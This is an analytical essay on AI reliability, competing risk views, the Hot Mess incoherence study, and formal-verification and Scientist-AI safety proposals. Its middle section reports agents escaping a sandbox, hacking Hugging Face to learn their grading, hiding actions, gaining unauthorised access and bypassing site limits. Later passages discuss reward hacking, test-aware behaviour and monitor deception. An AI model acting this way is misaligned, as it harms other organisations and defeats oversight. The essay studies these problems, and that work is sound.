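OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers delegate to AI agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

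Based on its curve, GPT-5 has a 44% chance of completing a three-hour task in METR's suite and a 31% chance of completing a six-hour one. By this rough comparison, OpenAI's agents did about as well on real work in October 2026 as GPT-5 had done on METR's tests 14 months earlier.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, sees a much larger gap at 80% success. Faisal gives his estimates of the real-world horizon as about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart would give roughly six and nine hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take longer than the staff who normally do such work. A two-hour task in METR's suite may therefore be a much shorter job for an insider. Some of the tasks that staff delegate may also be impossible, an objection that Naam addresses. It would be surprising if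 these two explanations accounted for a factor of 30 or 40.

Other tests from late 2026 also found that capable models fell short in ordinary use. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In November, NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots, which found that 14% of their October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Those questions are far easier than the mathematics that the best models now solve.

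### How can a system prove theorems and fail at easier work?

Models may seem reliable in mathematics partly because people see only the successes, but this can't be the whole explanation. In October, OpenAI's model made substantial progress on 9% of problems, a rate far too low for an airline's refund desk, where no proof checker stops a wrong refund from going out. But models can also do well at hard mathematics without a checker. On FrontierMath, a model must submit one answer without knowing whether it is right, and GPT-6 Astra still scored over 97% on the hardest part.

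Training probably explains more of this, since companies have concentrated reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where programs can score the attempts. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Progress had not sped up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without external tools. Recent training has not focused on working this way. Programs can score these tasks too, so the result suggests that training matters more than whether answers can be checked automatically, though Epoch AI had little early data for the comparison.

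Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's new tasks included designing AI evaluations, and that its staff found none of the models' designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving at such work, however. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

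The division between scorable and unscorable work doesn't fit all the evidence. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained models. Programs can test much of that code, and companies train models specifically to write code.

Agents may have failed some of those tasks because they lacked information that an experienced colleague would have. METR writes its tasks to be self-contained, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten habits and familiarity with the existing code. Similarly, a model can give an outdated answer about voting because it relies on old training data instead of looking up the current rules. Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same written request to a skilled outsider.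 If the outsider fails as often as the model, the problem is the request. Researchers could also give models the missing documents. If the models then improve sharply, they were already able to reason about the task.

Critics such as Marcus attribute models' unreliability to a lack of sound general reasoning. The Princeton study's best evidence for this is that rewording a request can change the outcome. Both versions contain the same information and the same program scores them, so neither missing context nor a difference in scoring method can explain the change. But a model with no general method should also do badly when researchers disguise a planning problem, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6% fewer tasks when Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. Models seem to have methods that carry over well in some fields and poorly in others, as one would expect if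 they learned them from uneven training.

Researchers could do a lot to separate these explanations with one experiment. They would take tasks that models fail in ordinary work and give the models all the background information a human colleague would have, a good checker with repeated attempts, or both. If the models still failed with both, that would suggest a problem with training or reasoning. To tell those two apart, researchers could train a model on the tasks it still failed and then test it in an unrelated field. If it improved only on tasks like those it had practised, it would have learned the tasks without learning to reason more generally.

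## Which dangers does each view put first?

People who have watched AI agents fail at routine office work will probably expect accidents from them, while those who have watched AI systems solve open problems in mathematics may worry more about what such systems could do against people's wishes. Much of the public argument about AI risk starts from this difference, but a view about reasoning doesn't imply a view about risk without several further assumptions.

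### From reasoning to risk

If language models reason unreliably, the dangers to put first are accidents, misinformation and misplaced trust. When people rely on a system whose mistakes nobody can predict, some of those mistakes will do harm. A patient might get the wrong dose, for example, or a voter might turn up on the wrong day.

The argument from strong, dependable reasoning to loss of control needs more steps. An AI system could do enormous harm on its own only if all of these were true:

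1. It can solve the problems involved, such as breaking into a well-defended network.
2. It can keep a long plan on track.
3. It pursues something that people did not intend.
4. It has access to the outside world, or can get it.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Good reasoning provides the first two and may help with the last two, but not the third. A malicious person can provide a harmful aim, so people who expect dependable reasoning also worry about powerful misuse.

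Suppose two researchers both see a 90% chance that AI will meet the first two conditions. One thinks there is then a 50% chance that the system has an unintended aim, and a 50% chance that it gets access and nobody stops it, for an overall risk of about 22%. The other puts those chances at 10% and 5%, for a risk of under 0.5%. These invented numbers illustrate how two people with the same view of machine reasoning can reach risk estimates that differ fifty-fold.

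A system that reasons poorly can also be dangerous. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, recalls the Morris worm of 1988, a small program that could not reason but copied itself from one computer to the next. Within a day it had infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time.

A capable but unreliable system can fail the people who trust it and still be a dangerous attacker if it can keep trying. An intruder usually finds out quickly whether a break-in has worked, so one success among many failures can be enough, as with a proof checker. If each of 300 agents has a 1% chance of getting past a barrier, and their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

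### The people who fear competence

LeCun shared his Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026).

Hinton explains his reasons with a hypothetical example in which better reasoning makes an AI system safer, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. The system's task is to reduce carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. A moderately intelligent system might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

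Hinton is still worried, because a system can understand what people meant without taking it into account. He says present systems mainly try to achieve whatever goal they are given. He expects them to adopt subgoals such as surviving or taking control, because these help with almost any task. He wants governments to have independent evaluators test models, and considers the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown better than nothing but not enough.

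Evan Hubinger works at Anthropic on alignment, which means making an AI system's aims match what people intend. In a September 2026 post, which Marcus (2026) reproduces in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI*, he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. His fear therefore depends on systems becoming much more competent than they are now.

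Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training gives a system aims that nobody chose, and that people could not stop a superintelligence from pursuing those aims. If they are right, present methods meet the third condition on the list almost automatically, and the last two follow from the system's intelligence. Most of the disagreement about extinction is over these claims, and experiments on arithmetic or puzzles are hardly relevant to them.

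Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, praises the book for getting people to take AI risk seriously but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. He accepts that machines will presumably become superintelligent one day, but argues that nobody has convincingly explained how a motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every person.

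### Two critics of LLMs and two policies

Marcus thinks people are too resilient, varied and spread out for machines to wipe out. But in his boycott essay he considers catastrophe a real risk, through events such as the release of AI-generated pathogens, wars that disinformation starts or escalates, and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He writes that current and near-future machines are a problem because they are too unreliable to trust, not because they are too smart, and that companies are giving them too much power. He wants a pause on building such systems, or at least on deploying them, until they are trustworthy. He doubts that governments will impose one, so he leans towards a public boycott. He also wants a deal with China.

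Marcus's examples don't fit this diagnosis perfectly. A model that helps someone design a pathogen or disable a power grid is dangerous because it is competent at that task. Unreliability explains why nobody can be sure the model will refuse, but it would also make the model's help less useful. The system Marcus fears is therefore closer to a capable but erratic one than to one that simply reasons badly.

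LeCun shares these doubts about LLMs but draws almost the opposite conclusion about policy. He told Forlini that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. At an event in Seoul on 12 October, he called an AI takeover science fiction and argued against slowing development, according to inews24's *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026). He said current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, that companies can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, and that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft. He also expects AI to improve gradually in many fields, so that no system will suddenly become powerful enough to take over.

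The two men agree about what LLMs lack but disagree about whether companies will keep such systems under control. In *Pause OpenAI, now* (Marcus, 2026), Marcus says he is frightened by OpenAI, not by the imminent arrival of general intelligence. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that testing had to go ahead as fast as possible.

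LeCun also thinks that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. This is hard to reconcile with his confidence, because an accident that competent people could easily have prevented will still happen if the people in charge are not competent. His company is trying to build machines that understand the world and plan. If it succeeds, he will no longer be able to argue that current AI is not smart enough, and will have to rely on his other arguments, about gradual progress and good standards.

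Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a position between the two. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without becoming anything like a separate species. On this view, the question is how people and institutions use AI, so its reliability matters a great deal. Kapoor also worked on the Princeton reliability study, which the Berkman Klein Center (2026) links to the same outlook.

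In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) revise some of their earlier views. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve in fields such as hacking because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are. They now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in AI control, methods for keeping agents from doing harm even if the agents' aims are wrong. They would still tackle specific dangers, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, instead of treating any rogue agent as the start of a catastrophe.

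### Consistent mistakes and inconsistent ones

All these researchers are partly guessing how future systems will fail. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence in current models' mistakes. A model that makes the same mistake every time may be pursuing the wrong goal, while one whose mistakes vary from one attempt to the next is behaving more like what the paper calls a hot mess.

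The researchers borrowed a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its individual answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is the model's *error-incoherence*:

error-incoherence = variance / error

Suppose a question has four options, A is correct, and a model chooses A 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The vector (1, 0, 0, 0) represents A, (0, 1, 0, 0) represents B, and so on. Error is the squared distance from the correct answer, so every wrong answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2, and the model's average error is 30% of 2, or 0.6. Its average answer is (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), so its bias² is 0.3² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.12. The variance is 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48.

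| How the model answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A 70% of the time, the others 10% each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 80% |

The last model is right most often but also has the highest incoherence, because incoherence measures only the kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a related formula based on probabilities, and found similar results with squared error.

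They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

In every setting, errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer half was about as accurate, but its errors were considerably more incoherent.

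Long reasoning may be more a symptom of the problem than its cause. When the researchers changed the models' settings to allow more reasoning, accuracy improved, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers helped more. With o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers averaged, while the bias stayed the same. But averaging can't fix an action an agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

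Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer mistakes on both easy and hard questions. Their errors were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small transformers to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these transformers grew, their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

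Hägele and colleagues, a team that includes Anthropic researchers, infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably do so inconsistently. They think failures resembling industrial accidents are more likely than consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal. This would support people who put accidents first.

### What the study cannot rule out

Bias can arise because a model departs from the objective it was trained on, or because that objective differs from what people wanted. The paper acknowledges that the second kind hardly arose in its study, because the tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that where developers specify the objective badly, this kind of bias would come to dominate as models improve and other errors shrink. They conclude that research on badly specified goals, and on models that exploit loopholes in their scoring, becomes relatively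 more important. This is close to Hinton's concern about systems that achieve whatever goal they are given.

A rise in variance's share of error also doesn't mean that accidents become more common. If a model's bias² falls from 6 to 0.5 and its variance from 4 to 1.5, incoherence rises from 40% to 75%, even though both kinds of error have decreased.

A more serious difficulty concerns rare but deliberate-looking harm. Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction p of its runs and behaves properly in the rest. With squared error, its bias² is 2p² and its variance is 2p(1 − p), so

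error-incoherence = 1 − p

A model that attacks a stranger's computer in one run out of a hundred would score 99% on incoherence, even if it carried out the attack with great skill and a clear purpose. High incoherence means that people can't tell which run will go wrong, but a run that goes wrong can still be competent and harmful.

The models in the study date from 2025 and were far less able to act in the world than those of late 2026. More recent events provide a different kind of evidence.

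### Agents on other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep them off the internet. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that they escaped during a security test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Kapoor and Narayanan say that hundreds of agents were involved and that they broke in to find out how the test was grading them.

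Anthropic found similar problems with its own models and described them in three 2026 reports. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* examines a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes milder cases on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies.

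| Agents | Did anyone mean to give them internet access? | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | No | Got online and hacked Hugging Face |
| Claude models in four cybersecurity tests | No, but a faulty set-up connected them | Gained unauthorised access to real systems |
| Claude Mythos 5 in the UK test | Yes | Took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs |
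| Claude in other evaluations and internal use | Yes | Worked around restrictions and submitted a sensitive form, with minimal impact |

LeCun blames these events on bad containment. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini, adding that the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who focus on the behaviour of "rogue" agents instead of management's decisions may end up building OpenAI's legal defence for it. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

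Containment clearly matters. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as severe as the first four, but most of those runs probably gave the model no chance to reach the internet, so the search doesn't give a failure rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs when the UK institute gave it internet access. The UK test also shows the limits of LeCun's explanation, because the model took those actions without having to break out of a sandbox. A faulty sandbox explains how an agent reached the internet, but not why it then attacked someone.

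Another reading is that the agents pursued their task competently but went past the limits people had set. Hinton notes that OpenAI's agents had instructions to find out how to exploit a software flaw, and that they worked out how to collaborate and hid their actions from researchers. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, points out that companies train agents to persist through difficult tasks, and that OpenAI also left its agents considerable freedom to decide how to do them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists reward hacking (earning a high score without doing what the task intended) and difficult tasks that gave the agents no safe way to stop. It also discusses gaps in OpenAI's safeguards.

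LeCun and Hinton both say that the agents pursued the goal they were given. This reassures LeCun because engineers can build better barriers, but it alarms Hinton because a more capable system might get past them.

The third reading is that the agents followed instructions unreliably, as Marcus's general argument would suggest. The UK result fits this reading: given the same task, the same model stayed within its limits in 34 runs and went beyond them in 9. By the formula above, that is an error-incoherence of about 79%. However, random mistakes should lead in many directions, and most of these led towards finishing the task. Three of the four kinds of action in Anthropic's October report were ways around an obstacle: exploiting a software flaw to run commands, getting at data behind a fee or an access token, and using link-shortening services to avoid a tool's limits. An agent's reason for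 overstepping was much easier to predict than whether it would overstep.

Marcus doesn't keep to one reading. He has also written that the agents "do what they are programmed to do", and that good security practice could probably have prevented the Hugging Face incident. *Dwarkesh Patels’s wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (Marcus, 2026) endorses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's warning that describing agents as giddy or desperate distracts people from the poor sandboxing. Seth is right that such words imply feelings for which the incident gives no evidence. But one can say that an agent pursued a high score without implying that it has feelings, just as one can predict that a chess program will defend its king without believing that it is afraid.

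Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents known by August to a failure of operational security and to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This combination fits the evidence better than any single cause. In the four cybersecurity tests, the models had also been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so a false belief about where they were may explain part of what they did.

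None of this shows an AI system pursuing a long-term aim of its own. The actions of OpenAI's agents served a narrower end, getting information about their grading. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the agents were bad at covering their tracks and far from causing serious harm, which supports their view that warning signs will appear early. People who fear loss of control can answer that a later model may be better at hiding, and that these agents acted before anyone stopped them.

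Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations in October. A company can do that in a test, but many customers pay for agents specifically to have them use the web. Stronger technical barriers only partly solve the problem for these customers, who also depend heavily on the agent stopping when it meets a restriction.

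## Would systems with more built-in structure be safer?

An agent that usually respects restrictions will sometimes ignore one, so some researchers want AI systems whose structure rules out forbidden actions. Safety would then depend less on how well training has shaped their behaviour. The strictest proposal requires a mathematical guarantee before the system acts.

### A water tank with a proof

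In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a guarantee with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to prove that the system meets the specification, or to put an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

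Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank, and tries to do most of its pumping when electricity is cheap. The specification requires the water level, h, to stay between 1 and 5 metres. According to the world model, the town's demand, d, lowers the level by 0.1 to 0.3 metres every minute, and the pump raises it by u, which can be anything from 0 to 0.5 metres:

next level = h + u − d

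The verifier has to consider the worst cases. If demand is high, the next level is h + u − 0.3, which must be at least 1. If demand is low, it is h + u − 0.1, which must be at most 5. A choice of u is therefore safe if

1.3 ≤ h + u ≤ 5.1

At 1.4 metres, the AI can leave the pump off and wait for cheaper electricity. If the level falls to 1.1 metres and the AI again proposes to wait, the verifier rejects the plan and a simple backup controller takes over. The backup adds 0.3 metres a minute when the level is below 3 metres, and nothing otherwise. This rule meets the condition at every level from 1 to 5 metres. So if the level starts within its limits, it will still be within them a minute later, and the same argument applies to every later minute.

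The proof covers every sequence of demands that the model allows, which no finite number of tests could do. It also doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the level would stay within its limits even if the AI were an LLM that reasoned badly or had the wrong aims.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | In the tank example | A weak version | An ambitious version |
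|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The ranges for demand and pumping | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics |
| Specification | A level between 1 and 5 metres | The general impressions of human judges | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | The check on h + u | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read |

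### What the proof leaves out

A warehouse catches fire, and firefighters draw enough water to lower the level by 0.8 metres a minute. Even with the pump at full power, the level falls by 0.3 metres a minute. The proof is still valid, but it applies only to a town without large fires.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can allow for errors in the world model. If the probability that the model is wrong at each step is at most ε, the system will stay safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This has the same form as LeCun's formula for accumulating errors. If ε is one in 100,000 per minute, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 98.6% for a day but only 0.5% for a year. These are minimums, since an error in the model won't necessarily empty the tank, but they show why it helps to give guarantees for short periods and renew them. A monitor can also compare the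 world with the model and switch to an emergency plan if the level falls faster than the model allows.

A system can also satisfy a specification exactly and still do harm. The tank's specification doesn't mention water quality, so a system that could choose its source might pump from a polluted river because that was cheaper. This problem gets worse as systems get better at planning, because they can find more ways to satisfy an incomplete specification.

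Writing a complete specification is much harder in open settings. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm and model what each piece of advice might lead to. They could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. LLMs can translate rules in ordinary language into formal ones, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that the translations usually have the right form but often the wrong meaning, in which case a proof based on them gives false assurance.

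The survey also describes a study of customer-service agents in which blocking most unsafe actions did not reliably lead to a safe result. For example, an agent might cancel a passenger's flight, as the rules allow, but the verifier might then block the replacement because it costs too much, leaving the passenger stranded.

*Containment Verification* (2026) proposes verifying only the boundary through which an agent acts. The guarantee holds only if every action passes through that boundary, so an overlooked network connection would defeat it. It also doesn't cover truthfulness or manipulation, which depend on what the agent's words mean, so an agent behind a perfect barrier might still persuade someone to open it.

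Verification also has theoretical limits. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify every acceptable case once the cases are complex enough, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a related theorem about AI agents. Verification can still be useful despite these limits, because a verifier can reject any plan it can't certify. It only has to recognise one safe way to run the town's pump, not all of them. However, the system will sometimes refuse to do something useful and harmless.

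Some critics think the world is too complicated to model at all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply convincingly that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They argue less convincingly that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. The AI's model might be unreadable to people, and an attacker needs to understand only one weakness, whereas a proof of safety has to cover them all.

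### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote that paper, has since proposed Scientist AI, a system with no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced the idea, and Bengio now leads research on it at the nonprofit LawZero. The system's central part, the Predictor, takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. The added structure is mainly in the data and the training. The Predictor includes a neural network, so the proposal is not a return to symbolic AI.

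The training data separate facts from claims. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company stating that its product is safe. The data record that the company said so, and the Predictor has to infer separately whether the product is safe. This should train it to explain what people write instead of imitating them.

The Predictor also learns only from fixed data, so training never rewards it for influencing events through its predictions. To illustrate the danger, LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup, then makes the prediction come true by playing badly for Brazil.

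Before releasing an answer, separate software uses the Predictor to estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, compared with giving no answer. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the software withholds it. The comparison uses odds, p / (1 − p). If the risk of harm without an answer were 1%, releasing the answer would raise the odds of harm from about 0.01 to 0.43, a factor of about 42.

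*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor that remains dangerous behind this guardrail. A dangerous Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in training rewards this. The proof assumes that such Predictors are rare among those that training could produce. The paper gives reasons to believe this assumption, but it still needs testing.

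The proof also doesn't cover honest mistakes due to missing data, deliberate misuse, or the safety of a larger agent that uses the Predictor. The researchers specify what separating facts from claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished method for doing so. People also want agents that do things, not only systems that answer questions. Bengio and colleagues would put any goals in separate code that people can audit, which brings back the problem of specifying those goals.

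### Built-in objectives and predictable programs

LeCun would keep the agent and build in its objectives. In his 2024 slides on objective-driven AI, a planner uses its world model to find the actions with the lowest total cost. Some costs measure progress on the task, and others are fixed guardrails. For the tank, the planner might minimise the electricity bill plus a large penalty for any predicted level outside the limits. The guardrail applies to every plan, and a user can't remove it by rewording a request, whereas rewording sometimes gets around the limits an LLM learned in training.

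But a plan is safe only if the world model is right, and LeCun's world models are learned, which puts them near the weak end of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. A planner that searches for the plan its model scores best may find one that scores well only because the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber saw this in their 2018 work on world models, where they trained an agent inside a learned imitation of a video game. The agent discovered ways of moving that stopped the imitation's monsters from firing, but these did not work in the real game. Making the imitation less predictable helped but was not guaranteed to prevent the problem.

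Marcus doubts that training can make LLMs safe. In Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he said that "you can't really align them". The explicit rules he favours would restore the determinism that people expect of ordinary software, where the same input always produces the same output.

An LLM can give different answers to the same prompt even without random sampling. *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* traces part of the variation to the way computers round numbers. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If a chip adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next, the tiny difference can change which token ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then change too.

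Determinism makes failures easier to reproduce and fix, but it doesn't prevent them. The blog post *Deterministic, But Not Reliable* points out that people may be less likely to notice a mistake if it is the same every time. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after lift-off because a number in its guidance software was too large for the space provided. Engineers had reused the software from Ariane 4, whose flight path kept that number small. The backup computer ran the same software and failed in the same way.

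Being able to inspect a system probably matters more than determinism, because someone can find a bad rule before it does damage. Every step of Case and Danger's symbolic program is readable, for example, but the program solves far fewer ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than the best systems that use neural networks. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains why some abilities are hard to write as readable rules, giving the example of a physicist who can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother.

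Hybrids offer a compromise in which people can check a system's output without understanding how it was produced. Chiatti and colleagues note that AlphaProof's proofs can be verified even though nobody can see why its network proposed a particular step. That is enough for mathematics, where only a correct proof is needed, but it is less reassuring for an agent that could do many other things.

### How the plans changed in 2026

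The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple founded. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying "gatekeeper".

ARIA has since changed that plan because of progress in AI. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the programme had cancelled its work on specialised AI because he expected ordinary leading models to gain most of the necessary abilities soon anyway. His successor as director, Ammann, moves £18 million from that work to tools for modelling and proof in the updated plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann also considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before. ARIA adds on its *Safeguarded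 AI* page that the programme had hoped high-risk AI might not become openly available, but that this hope proved false.

The programme, which is due to end in 2027, has also dropped a second round of projects on physical systems. It is instead giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, some of which aim to contain AI agents or protect the code on Android devices. Most of this work uses AI to make other systems safer, a more modest goal than making AI itself provably safe.

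It is also more achievable. About a decade ago, a US military research programme built verified software for vehicles including a helicopter, and the verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest other narrow uses, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. AI should make such proofs much easier to write. But Ammann points out that as checking proofs becomes routine, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to examine carefully.

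LawZero has more money but a similarly practical first goal. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to CAD $300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero wants to start with a guardrail that companies can attach to their existing models.

### Training good behaviour and testing for it

The companies that build the leading LLMs rely mainly on training to make them safe, including reinforcement learning in which people or other models judge the answers. Testers then try to provoke bad behaviour, and the developers train the model against whatever the testers find. The main advantage is that nobody has to define harm. The model learns the concept from text and examples, much as people do, and can apply it to requests that nobody anticipated.

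The training rewards whatever the judges approve of, which may include flattery or a convincing falsehood. Bengio and colleagues argue that training a model to imitate people and seek their approval could also give it goals nobody intended.

Testing also has limits. If a model fails at a rate r, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ, so n tests without a failure give 95% confidence only that r is below about 3/n. Showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure, in conditions like those of actual use, which also change. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

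A model might also behave well only while people are testing it. An article in Scientific American argues that no test can rule this out, because a model that always tells the truth and one that will start lying once it gains power give identical answers until then. The logic is correct, but it applies equally to employees, whom people still trust to some extent. The problem is more worrying for AI because some models can recognise when they are being tested. Examining a model's internal activity may help, although researchers can so far explain only part of it.

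A developer can use proofs for limits that people can state exactly, such as which files an agent may open or how much it may spend, and training for everything else. How much this combination helps depends on whether the safeguards fail together, a question that *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines for several safety methods. Two safeguards that each miss 1% of dangerous actions will both miss one in 10,000 if they fail independently, but the second adds nothing if they always fail on the same actions. An LLM that monitors a similar LLM may be deceived by the same message. A verified spending limit would still hold, but it wouldn't stop a harmful purchase that costs less than the limit.
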